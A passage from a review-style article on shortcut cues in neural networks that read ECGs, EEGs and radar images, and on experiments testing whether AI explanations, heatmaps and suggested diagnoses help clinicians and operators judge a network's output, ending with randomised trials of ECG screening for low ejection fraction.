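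The networks were also sensitive to timing. In the worst case, shifting the recordings by a fraction of a second lowered accuracy from 86% to 76% for one network and from 89% to 77% for the other. Czerkawski and colleagues then gave the networks an input that records how often each velocity recurs but not when. Under the same shifts, accuracy was 85% and 86%. This correction works because it removes the unwanted information before training, so someone must first know what that information is.

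### Recording machines, pacemakers and patients in ECGs

An ECG machine's filters and electronics affect every sample in a recording, so there is no separate background to blank out. Researchers usually change which patients they test the model on instead.

*Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms* tests networks for a range of heart conditions with and without patients who have a pacemaker or an implanted defibrillator. Excluding these patients hardly changed the average AUROC, but it lowered the AUROC by 3.2% for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm that doctors often treat with a defibrillator, and by 1.6% for AV block, a common reason for a pacemaker. The networks may have used signs of the treatment to detect the disease, or patients with implants might have more obvious disease. Separating the two explanations would require erasing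 the pacing spikes and leaving the rest of the ECG unchanged.

Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, designed a test for cues that cannot be cut out of the trace. They took 8,888 ECGs from PTB-XL, recorded on two machines. The ECGs were normal in 82% of cases on one machine and 29% on the other, so a network could use the machine as a clue to the diagnosis. They left each foundation model unchanged and trained two output heads on its representation. They trained the exposed head on the data as collected, and the control head on the same ECGs weighted so that machine and diagnosis were unrelated.

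They then tested both heads on the same held-out ECGs under two sets of weights, one that kept the link between machine and diagnosis and one that reversed it. If both machines had supplied equally many ECGs, for example, reversing the link would give normal ECGs from the first machine a weight of 29/82 ≈ 0.35 and abnormal ones 71/18 ≈ 3.9. With A as the weighted AUROC, the excess vulnerability is

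$$G=\big(A_{\text{kept}}-A_{\text{reversed}}\big)_{\text{exposed}}-\big(A_{\text{kept}}-A_{\text{reversed}}\big)_{\text{control}}$$

Subtracting the control head's loss removes the effect of the reweighting. G was 0.023 for ECGFounder and 0.060 for another model, CLEF-Small. G was practically zero, as expected, for a pair of machines with almost no link to the diagnosis.

Probe accuracy would have given the wrong ranking of how much the two models relied on information about the recording machine. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could identify the machine with an AUROC of 0.96 from ECGFounder's representation and 0.90 from CLEF-Small's, but the head on CLEF-Small relied more on that information.

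Mussabayeva and colleagues also tried to remove the cue by deleting one direction from the representation. This cut ECGFounder's G by 91% and lowered its ordinary AUROC by only 0.004. For CLEF-Small, it cut G by 63% but lowered AUROC by 0.039, evidently because the direction also carried diagnostic information. That drop exceeded the limit of 0.01 they had set in advance, so they rejected the correction.

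The two machines served different patients at different times, so the machine used is also partly a proxy for the patient's age and sex and the year of recording. A head that received only these three variables had a G of 0.061. A hospital that standardised its machines might therefore leave much of the shortcut in place.

*Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation* separates the effects of patient selection on training and on testing in networks that look for signs of atrial fibrillation in ECGs recorded during normal rhythm. A twelve-lead network trained and tested on patients matched with similar controls had an AUROC of 0.76. One trained and tested on unmatched patients had an AUROC of 0.84, which fell to 0.76 when it was tested on the matched patients. The network trained on matched patients also improved, to 0.81, when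 tested on the unmatched ones. Although the fall from 0.84 looks like the effect of removing a shortcut, more than half of the gap came from an easier test and would have appeared even if training had taught the network no demographic shortcut.

Hospitals can differ in machines, patients and procedures at once. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) reports that the usual test, which mixes ECGs from every source into both the training and test sets, consistently overestimates accuracy at new sources. Holding out a whole source gave nearly unbiased but more variable estimates. The study with the pacemaker test found little effect when it held out either of two large hospitals from a group of 14. Average AUROC rose by 1.38% for one and fell by 1.34% for the other. Hospitals with similar machines and procedures would produce this result,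 so holding one out is a weak test unless it differs from the rest.

The training data for a 2025 competition to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, allowed an obvious shortcut. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes three training sources, two Brazilian and one German. All 1,631 ECGs in one Brazilian source came from infected patients. All 21,779 in the German source, PTB-XL, counted as uninfected and were sampled 500 times per second, compared with 400 in both Brazilian sources. A network that recognised German recordings could label them correctly without detecting any sign of Chagas disease.

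The score was the share of infected patients whom a network placed in the top 5% of its ranking, so random ranking would score 0.05. The median was 0.279 on the validation data and 0.275 on new data from the same source, but 0.100 on one of the other hidden sources. This 64% drop doesn't prove that the networks had learned to recognise sources, because the patients may also have differed. One could test this by retraining the networks without the two one-sided sources and checking whether the score on the difficult source improved.

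### The same person in training and test sets

Researchers often create a shortcut in EEG studies by the way they split the data. They cut each recording into short segments to get more training examples, then assign the segments to training and test sets at random. Five minutes of EEG gives 150 two-second segments, so nearly every participant has segments in both sets. A network can then give the right diagnosis by recognising the person's EEG, without learning anything about the disease. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test set gets into training.

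Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the effect of leakage by changing only how they split the data. Their network was trained to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Its accuracy was 99.8% when they split EEG segments at random between the training and test sets, but fell to 53.0%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, when they kept all of a person's segments in the same set.

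The accuracy of a second network, which detected seizures in 14 people with epilepsy, fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. The drop was smaller because each person had segments with and without seizures, so the network couldn't classify a segment just by identifying the person. Brookshire and colleagues then reviewed 63 published studies and found only 17 that clearly avoided this leakage.

Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, found the same problem in two unrelated groups, using a conventional classifier rather than a neural network. For attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and controls) fell from 95.6% with a random split of windows to 61.0% when Aggul held out whole participants. For Parkinson's disease, it fell from 92.0% to 56.2%. Consecutive two-second windows overlapped by half, so the random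 split could even put the same second of EEG in both the training and test sets. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* also reports a drop of more than 24 points for conventional classifiers, but it uses the same 121 children, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Test data can leak into a model even when participants are split properly, if researchers use everyone's data in an earlier step. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a review, reports that only 22% of studies had at least one analysis free of leakage. In every study that selected its features from a larger set, test data influenced the selection. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compares more than 100,000 trained models, recommends splitting by person unless the system is meant to work on people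 it has already seen, as many brain-computer interfaces are.

Splitting the data by person prevents a network from scoring well by recognising individuals, but the network can still use traits that happen to differ between the groups. In Brookshire and colleagues' data, the people with Alzheimer's disease were on average ten years older than the comparison group. A network that estimated age could have scored above chance on new people from the same clinic, and some EEG foundation models do entangle age with abnormality.

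Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, studied this problem in LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. An earlier evaluation had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 for detecting stress in a dataset of only 17 people, but the same people appeared in the training and test sets. When Lin and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training set, balanced accuracy was 0.43 to 0.50. Differences between people accounted for a share of the variation in the models' representations that was 13 to 89 times as large as in random data. Training the models further to predict a diagnosis or mental state increased that share in every case.

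They then removed one possible source of identity from the EEG itself. Power in an EEG falls smoothly with frequency, with peaks such as the alpha rhythm on top:

$$\log_{10}P(f)=b-\chi\log_{10}f+\text{peaks}$$

The height *b* and slope *χ* of this background vary from person to person but are fairly stable within a person. Lin and colleagues estimated them for each recording, divided the background out of the spectrum and turned the result back into a signal. A probe then identified people 9 to 19 percentage points less accurately from the representations of LaBraM and CBraMod. Its accuracy did not measurably change for REVE, whose representations must therefore identify people some other way.

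They also erased the directions in the representation that best separate individuals. Where everyone had been recorded in both states, such as resting and doing mental arithmetic, this improved detection of the state by 6 to 12 points in their main tests. The same correction won't work for a disease, because each person either has it or doesn't, so erasing all the average differences between people also erases the signs of the disease.

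Mussabayeva and colleagues tested a recording cue they could fully control, the reference point against which EEG voltages are measured. They could recalculate a recording for another reference without changing anything about the patient. They trained a classifier head on data in which one reference was linked to abnormal EEGs. Reversing that link lowered its AUROC by about 0.2 more than it lowered the control head's. Switching the reference of a single recording changed the head's decision in 44.5% of cases, compared with 13.8% for the control.

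Deleting two directions from the representation removed the problem without changing accuracy on ordinary tests, so those tests would never have revealed it. This is a cleaner demonstration than the one with ECG machines, because the researchers had planted the cue and knew what result a correct test should give.

### Cues that nobody thought to remove

Each of these experiments tests a cue that researchers already suspect, such as the ground, the machine or the person's identity. They are good at showing whether that cue predicts the label, and the versions that reverse or break the link can show whether a network depends on it. A negative result doesn't rule out other cues, and it may not rule out the tested one either. Suppose a network calls an ECG abnormal if it detects either a certain machine's filter or the electrical hum of a certain ward, and sick patients' recordings have both.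 Removing either one alone doesn't change the network's answer, because the other is still there. Researchers would have to remove both at once to find the dependence, and ten suspected cues can be removed in 1,023 different combinations.

Testing on data from a new hospital or scene can reveal the effect of a cue that nobody suspected, but it doesn't identify the cue. Hughes and colleagues never found out why their network did so much worse in the UK Biobank. Most of the drop in performance that Shaya found in new scenes is also unexplained, since it remained after the surroundings were removed.

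Identifying possible shortcuts depends on knowing how the data were collected. Mussabayeva and colleagues could test for the effect of the recording machine only because PTB-XL lists which machine recorded each ECG. For MSTAR, the collection details that might explain why the ground differs between vehicles aren't public. Li and colleagues suggest that the vegetation's height, density and water content could play a part, but researchers outside the programme can't check this.

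## How clinicians and operators respond to explanations

Finding a shortcut takes a whole dataset and access to the network. A doctor or radar operator has one signal, one output and perhaps an explanation, and has to decide whether to accept the output. An explanation helps if it leads people to accept more correct outputs or fewer wrong ones. To test this, researchers have to compare people's decisions with and without the explanation. Asking people what they think of an explanation is easier and much more common, but their answers can be a poor guide to how it affects their decisions.

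### Eight readers and 100 EEGs

Barnett and colleagues built ProtoPMed-EEG, a network that classifies EEGs by comparing them with stored examples, and tested it with people who might use it when no specialist is available. The participants included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields including neurology and dermatology. None was an EEG expert. Of the 13 people invited, eight completed the study. Each classified the same 100 EEGs in two stages, two weeks apart, with the network's help in only one stage, chosen at random. In that stage, participants saw a similar stored EEG and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six classes.

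All eight users were more accurate with help, and their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. They recognised 45% of the seizures without help and 65% with it. Any two users gave the same answer 62% of the time with help, up from 47%.

This large gain isn't evidence that the explanation helped, because Barnett and colleagues compared assistance with no assistance, and no group saw the bar chart without the stored EEG. A user who ignored the stored EEG and always chose the tallest bar would also have improved if the network was more accurate than the user. It probably was, since the researchers had picked EEGs on which experts strongly agreed. Practice may also have contributed, because five of the eight users had the unassisted stage first, but it can't explain the whole gain, since the three who started with assistance also did better with it.

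The averages also combine EEGs that the network classified correctly with those it misclassified, so they don't show whether the stored examples helped anyone notice a mistake, which matters most for appropriate reliance.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate from ultrasound images how far along a pregnancy was, first unaided, then with a model's predictions, and finally with both the predictions and explanations based on stored examples. The predictions alone reduced the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The effect of adding explanations varied from person to person. The EEG study could easily have added a third stage like this, though its eight users would have been too few to detect a small difference.

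### Wrong advice on ECGs

ECG machines have printed suggested diagnoses for decades, so researchers could study how doctors respond to automated advice long before neural networks became common. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such advice despite contrary evidence. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, measured it in thirty junior doctors at a Czech hospital, half of them training in cardiology. The doctors read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. In one phase they had no suggestions. In another, each ECG came with one suggested diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong half the time. In the last, they chose from four suggestions, one of which was always right.

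The cardiology trainees accepted 89.6% of the correct suggestions and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other doctors accepted 87.5% and 42.3%, though the difference between the groups on wrong suggestions could be due to chance. Both groups could therefore partly tell good advice from bad, but they did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. *Automation bias in medicine*, which analyses what appear to be the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. It also weakened the link between a doctor's confidence and accuracy.

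Accuracy was higher with four suggestions than with none. Novotny and colleagues think several options keep readers from fixing on the first diagnosis they see. They may be right, but the list always included the correct diagnosis, which a real device could leave out, and everyone did this phase last, after reading the ECGs twice.

Acceptance rates probably depend on how often earlier advice was right. In Novotny and colleagues' study, half of the single suggestions were wrong, which gave attentive readers a reason to be suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammogram study in which the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when the suggestions were right. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy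 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A network that is usually right may therefore leave doctors less prepared for its mistakes.

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* found that doctors changed about 30% of 159,630 automated ECG reports in everyday practice. Doctors with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7%, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. These figures measure doctors' willingness to disagree with the software, but they don't show how many of the changes were corrections or how many errors the doctors left in the other 70%.

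None of these ECG studies gave readers an explanation of the suggested diagnosis, so their results are a baseline for judging explanations. A useful explanation would reduce how often readers accept wrong suggestions, from 30.7% or 42.3%, without greatly reducing how often they accept correct ones.

### Showing doctors where to look

Grundgeiger, Kutter and colleagues came closer to testing explanations in *Tell Me or Show Me?* (2025). They asked 23 doctors at a German hospital to diagnose nine ECGs each. Three were plain, three had coloured marks on the segments relevant to the diagnosis, and three came with a written diagnosis. The researchers told the doctors that a very good but imperfect algorithm had produced the marks and diagnoses, but they had prepared these themselves, and all were correct. An eye tracker recorded where the doctors looked.

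| Measure | Plain ECG | Marked ECG | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Viewing time spent on relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

The marks simulated a heatmap that always agreed with an expert. They led doctors to spend far more time on the right segments, but the gain in accuracy over the plain ECG was not statistically significant, and doctors who looked longer at those segments were no more likely to be right. Perhaps they could already find the abnormal part of the trace but had trouble interpreting it. However, with only three ECGs per condition, the study could easily have missed a real gain of ten points.

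The written diagnosis was always right and raised doctors' accuracy significantly, but only to 80%. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some doctors rejected it because they couldn't find support for it in the trace, and that showing the marks alongside might have convinced them. This is a good argument for heatmaps when the diagnosis is right, but the same marks could also convince doctors of a wrong diagnosis, which this experiment didn't test.

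*ProtoSSL* has a similar gap. In its study, seven fourth-year medical students compared the explanations of two ECG networks that use stored examples, and saw only ECGs that both networks had classified correctly. This prevents the students from favoring a network merely because it is more accurate, but it also removes every case in which an explanation could have helped them notice that a network was wrong.

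*Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025) registered an experiment to make the missing comparison between showing readers a network's output with and without a heatmap. About 130 doctors and medical students were to look for heart attacks on ECGs, first unaided and then with a network's estimate of the probability. A randomly chosen half would also see a Grad-CAM heatmap. Data collection was due to end in December 2025. The result would apply only to Grad-CAM, which did worst when Arends and colleagues tested whether heatmaps highlight what an ECG network depends on. Finding no difference between the groups would therefore leave open whether a more faithful heatmap would have an effect.

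### Explanations of biased advice

A larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), combined explanations with wrong advice, although participants did not read signals. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, each of which could involve pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

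Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations didn't prevent the harm. This is strong evidence that showing clinicians what a model bases its predictions on isn't enough for them to recognize that it is biased.

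There is no obvious reason to expect ECG or EEG readers to detect a network's errors better than the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. A heatmap on the QRS complex gives a cardiologist less information than a highlighted region in a medical image gives a clinician, because the QRS complex is plausibly relevant to almost every heart condition. But a heatmap that highlighted electrical noise between beats might be an obvious warning. How well people detect errors therefore probably depends on whether the network's mistakes produce strange-looking explanations, and that study can't show whether they do for signals.

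### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Suppose that a system is right with probability *p*, and a reader working alone is right with probability *h*. An explanation raises the reader's acceptance of correct advice by Δ_c and of wrong advice by Δ_w. If the reader's own accuracy is the same in both situations, overall accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A=p\,(1-h)\,\Delta_c-(1-p)\,h\,\Delta_w$$

The first term counts cases in which a reader who would have been wrong now accepts a correct answer, and the second counts cases in which a reader who would have been right now accepts a wrong one. *Painting the Black Box White*, a study of explanations in ECG reading, calls the first kind of change positive dominance and the second negative dominance.

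If an explanation is merely persuasive, it raises acceptance of correct and incorrect advice by the same amount Δ, and the formula reduces to Δ(p − h). Such an explanation improves accuracy whenever the system is more accurate than the reader, even though it contains no useful information about the individual case. For a reader who is right 60% of the time, an explanation that raises acceptance by ten points raises accuracy by three points if the system is right 90% of the time, and lowers it by one point if the system is right 50% of the time. If researchers provide only correct advice, a persuasive explanation can't lower accuracy. In practice, cases that are hard for the system are often hard for the reader too, which makes the harm smaller than the formula predicts.

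This partly explains the mixed results in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The review covered 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, four of which used ECGs. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that people did worse than with unexplained advice.

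The five positive results are weaker than they look. In two of the studies, all the AI advice was correct. In one of these, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, marks on the image helped doctors from other fields considerably more than they helped radiologists. The other, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), compared explained AI advice with a standard clinical score. Like the ProtoPMed-EEG study, it is flawed because no group received the AI's advice without an explanation. Jackson and colleagues report that in two more of the five studies, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Average performance can still improve in that case if the system is right often enough.

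More encouragingly, two studies in the review found that explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it. Explanations can therefore reveal errors, but researchers can't assume that they will.

A 2026 review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports more positive results. Performance improved in 23 of 34 assessments, and trust or confidence improved in 24 of 33. However, most of the performance studies compared people's accuracy before and after they received the AI's help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with a system that included SmoothGrad heatmaps, but the prediction alone might account for the whole gain. Jackson and colleagues' figures are a better guide to what explanations add, though they also include at least one such comparison.

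Trust is a flawed measure of whether explanations help, because more trust is good only when the advice is right. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies, all using images or tabular data. Explanations raised trust in five, had no effect in three, and could do either in the other two, depending on the explanation. In one of the ten, 41 people who prescribe or dispense chemotherapy were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them recognise incorrect recommendations. In interviews for a related study, some users skipped the explanations, and others consulted them mainly to confirm what they already thought.

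*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 studies. Of the 53 that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported that some formats overloaded people or made them rely too much on the system, with some studies reporting both. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 did so mainly by asking people about it.

One study in their review used a network's attention to guide the person interpreting the EEG rather than to justify the network's answer. It turned newborns' EEGs into sound and used the attention to compress about an hour of recording into five seconds. Listeners could tell whether a seizure was present about as accurately as experienced specialists who read the full EEG. Such guidance is easier to evaluate than a justification because researchers only need to check whether listeners detect the seizures.

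### Explanations in words

Written explanations are becoming easier to produce, and Ma and Wang's system for EEG models already uses a large language model to write them. However, experiments with medical images suggest caution. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students on chest X-rays and found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance on the AI's advice, though they could be helpful when combined with a heatmap. Explanations were also much more useful when their quality matched that of the advice, with good explanations accompanying correct advice and poor ones accompanying wrong advice.

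That condition is hard to meet with a language model, which explains wrong diagnoses as fluently as right ones. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Such explanations raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague, generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than other participants and did best when they saw only the prediction. Digital Health Insights, apparently reporting on the same study, gives an improvement of 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with a language model's explanation. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't prove that the explanations did harm, but it offers no sign that they helped.

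People in that study also relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own opinion. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first would reduce this effect. But Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which performance was better when the AI's advice came first. Both results make sense if people accept advice more often when they see it first, because this improves their performance when the AI is accurate and worsens it otherwise. The best order for an ECG device may therefore depend on whether it is more accurate than the doctors using it.

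Showing the doctor how certain the system is would be simpler than giving an explanation. Jackson and colleagues describe an ECG study that did this for heart attacks. Doctors' diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the software reported high certainty, possibly because the doctors then deferred to it. A probability can mislead in the same way as a heatmap if the system is confident and wrong, but its error rate is easy to measure. When the software reports 90% certainty, it should be correct in about nine out of ten cases.

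### Military operators

The best-known public experiment on automation bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn varied how they described the source of the advice but gave no reasons for its individual answers, so the experiment did not test explanations.

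The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, so their results can't be applied directly to trained operators reading a radar display under time pressure. The result does suggest that a short introduction to AI could leave recruits more inclined to over-rely on it than no introduction. That would be worth testing on operators before an armed force relies on such training as a safeguard.

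No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether a neural network's explanations help radar or sonar operators make better decisions. The medical results are a weak substitute because a doctor usually has other information about the patient and can order another test, while an operator may have only the echo and a few seconds to decide.

Shaya's network identified nearly all vehicles in familiar scenes but fewer than a quarter in new ones. A heatmap that neatly outlined every vehicle, as some SAR methods tend to do, might make operators more willing to accept the network's answers in both settings. That would help in familiar scenes, but in new ones it would do harm if operators working alone were more accurate than the network. They could not tell from the heatmap that the setting had changed.

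Researchers could use Shaya's datasets, where the true vehicle types are known, to test directly whether heatmaps change how often operators accept a network's wrong answers. They could show trained operators images from familiar and new scenes, giving one group only the network's answer and the other the answer with a heatmap.

### What clinicians say they want

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, including emergency doctors, cardiologists, anaesthetists and general practitioners, about ECG software. Most distrusted the software they already had, and several said they had been trained to ignore it. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine reported a severe heart attack that the doctor couldn't see on the trace.

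They were much more hopeful about future AI. Most said they wouldn't need to understand how a highly accurate algorithm reached its answer. An emergency doctor said they had so much else to deal with that they would rather know less. Some compared the algorithm to an experienced colleague who reads ECGs partly by instinct. A minority wanted explanations so they could learn an algorithm's weaknesses or reassure patients.

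The interviewers had defined explainability as the ability to fully comprehend every step of the calculation. Few doctors would demand that, so the clinicians' answers don't necessarily support London's position that accuracy matters more than understanding, though they sound like it. The clinicians also liked pictures showing which part of the ECG an algorithm had used, and many researchers would call such a picture an explanation. The interviews are therefore better evidence that clinicians don't ask for a complete account of the calculation than that they are indifferent to heatmaps. The pictures also came from the interviewers' own rule-based algorithm, so they couldn't misrepresent what it had computed, as a neural network's heatmap can.

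One participant said highlighting was appealing because it "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". This added weight makes an unfaithful heatmap dangerous. Another worried that highlighting one part of the trace would make doctors neglect the rest. Many of the doctors in Grundgeiger and colleagues' experiment made the same complaint after using marked ECGs, which they found distracting and hard to ignore.

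Beck and John (2025), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, showed medical professionals mock-ups of a red and green heatmap and a counterfactual display. The counterfactual display had three traces: the patient's ECG, a version altered just enough to count as normal, and an average example of the suspected rhythm disorder. All five respondents preferred the heatmap because it clearly showed which parts of the ECG mattered. Five people are too few to represent the profession, and the heatmap annotated a single trace, while the counterfactual display required them to compare three by eye. A counterfactual drawn over the original ECG, with the altered wave in colour, might have done better.

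Preferences also change with the task. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' review, people who worked with chemotherapy found counterfactuals and examples easier to understand than other kinds of explanation. A counterfactual for a prescription can be one sentence, such as "with a higher blood count, the recommendation would change", but a counterfactual for an ECG is another recording made up of 30,000 voltages.

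Developers often present favourable opinions as if they were evidence of benefit. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report combining Shapley values with text from a language model increased their trust in an ECG network. Nine said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The survey didn't test whether they could tell the network's correct outputs from its mistakes. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians elsewhere found heatmaps only somewhat helpful, mostly as reassurance, and rarely changed a patient's treatment because of them.

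In studies that measured both, clinicians' opinions of decision support didn't always match their decisions. In the study by Grundgeiger and colleagues, 14 of 23 doctors preferred the written diagnosis, the format that helped them most, but the doctors reported less autonomy with either kind of support than with the plain ECG. In the study by Gomez and colleagues, 121 telehealth providers diagnosed throat infections more accurately with explained AI advice than with the clinical score. They agreed with the AI more often but said they trusted it less, and they asked for more confirmatory tests. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown that they followed the AI in their diagnoses while allowing for the possibility that it was wrong in their plans for the patient.

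All seven ProtoPMed-EEG users who answered the survey believed they had become better at identifying EEG patterns after the assisted stage, and all would recommend the system to medical professionals learning to do so. The rise from 47% to 71% doesn't confirm this belief, because users had the network's help when they scored 71%. To test whether users had learned anything, Barnett and colleagues would have to compare the unassisted scores of those who had used the network first with the scores of those who hadn't, and only three of the eight had used it first.

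## Clinical trials, monitors in use and a military accident

In the main randomised trials of ECG networks, researchers gave the network's output to some clinicians during ordinary care, withheld it from others, and counted diagnoses or deaths. No group received an explanation of the output, so the trials can't show whether one would have helped. They do test London's view that doctors can use a system well without understanding it if there is good evidence that it works.

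### Screening for a weak heart

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) reports the best-known of these trials, EAGLE, which randomly assigned 120 primary care teams in Minnesota and Wisconsin either to receive a network's results or to work as usual. The teams' patients included 22,641 adults who had an ECG and no known heart failure. Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients whose teams received the results were newly diagnosed with an ejection fraction of 50% or less, compared with 1.6% of patients whose teams worked as usual.

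*Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes the two versions of the report that clinicians saw. The negative version required no action. The positive version suggested an ultrasound scan of the heart, and a positive result also triggered an email. The report briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for questions, but neither the trial's publications nor its focus groups mention any reason specific to the patient.

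Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, ran a similar trial at a Taiwanese hospital with 13,631 patients whose doctors were not cardiologists. In one group, doctors saw an on-screen alert if a patient was at high risk. Within 30 days, 1.5% of patients in that group received a new diagnosis, compared with 1.1% in the group without alerts. Doctors could have patients in both groups and may have applied what they learned from the alerts to patients without them, which would have made the difference look smaller.

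The overall results are similar, but the alerts seem to have worked in different ways. The table covers only patients the network flagged, including those in the usual-care groups, whose doctors didn't see the result. The EAGLE figures in the last row are the second row divided by the first.

| Flagged patients | EAGLE, alert | EAGLE, usual care | Taiwan, alert | Taiwan, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
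| Had an ultrasound scan | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Diagnoses per 100 scans | 39 | 38 | 34 | 20 |

In EAGLE, the alert led doctors to scan more of the flagged patients. It added 11.5 scans and 5 diagnoses per 100 flagged patients, so about 43% of the extra scans found a low ejection fraction. These extra patients were at least as likely to have a low ejection fraction as those doctors would have scanned anyway, which is good evidence that the network gave doctors information they lacked. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports the same pattern for ejection fractions of 40% or less, which 22.1% of scans found with the alert and 22.7% without it.

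In the Taiwanese trial, doctors who saw the alert scanned slightly fewer flagged patients but found more disease than doctors who didn't. Tsai and colleagues think this is because they consulted cardiologists more often, for 29.3% of flagged patients compared with 23.5% without the alert. If so, people sorted the flagged patients better than the network had. But the patients who get a scan are not a random sample, and the researchers looked at consultations only after seeing the data. Deaths within 30 days didn't differ significantly between the groups. Bollmann and colleagues point out that neither trial was designed to show that earlier diagnosis benefits patients.

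Half of the flagged patients in EAGLE never had a scan, despite the alert. In *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 of the clinicians, choosing teams that had followed the recommendations most and least often. One clinician had received alerts about patients with known heart disease and began to disregard the alerts. Another received an alert about a patient with end-stage liver failure. A heatmap wouldn't have helped in either case, because the clinician's objection came from the patient's history, not the ECG.

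Some clinicians said that the lack of an explanation made positive results hard to discuss with patients. One disliked the idea of calling somebody unexpectedly to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". But their suggestions for improving the tool were mostly about proof of better outcomes, cost, workflow and who was responsible for following up. They rarely opened the full report after the email arrived, so they might not have looked at an explanation there.

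*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined these two trials with a third from Nigeria and found that screening raised new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian trial enrolled women who were pregnant or had recently given birth, and used a digital stethoscope as well as ECGs. It found weak pumping in 4.1% of the screened group and 2.0% of the others, according to the review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. But every woman in the screened group had an ultrasound scan under the trial's rules, and scanning more people finds more disease even without a network. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as high in their text but low in their table. The low rating is easier to defend,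 though EAGLE alone is fairly strong evidence that the alerts lead to more diagnoses.

### An alert that reduced deaths

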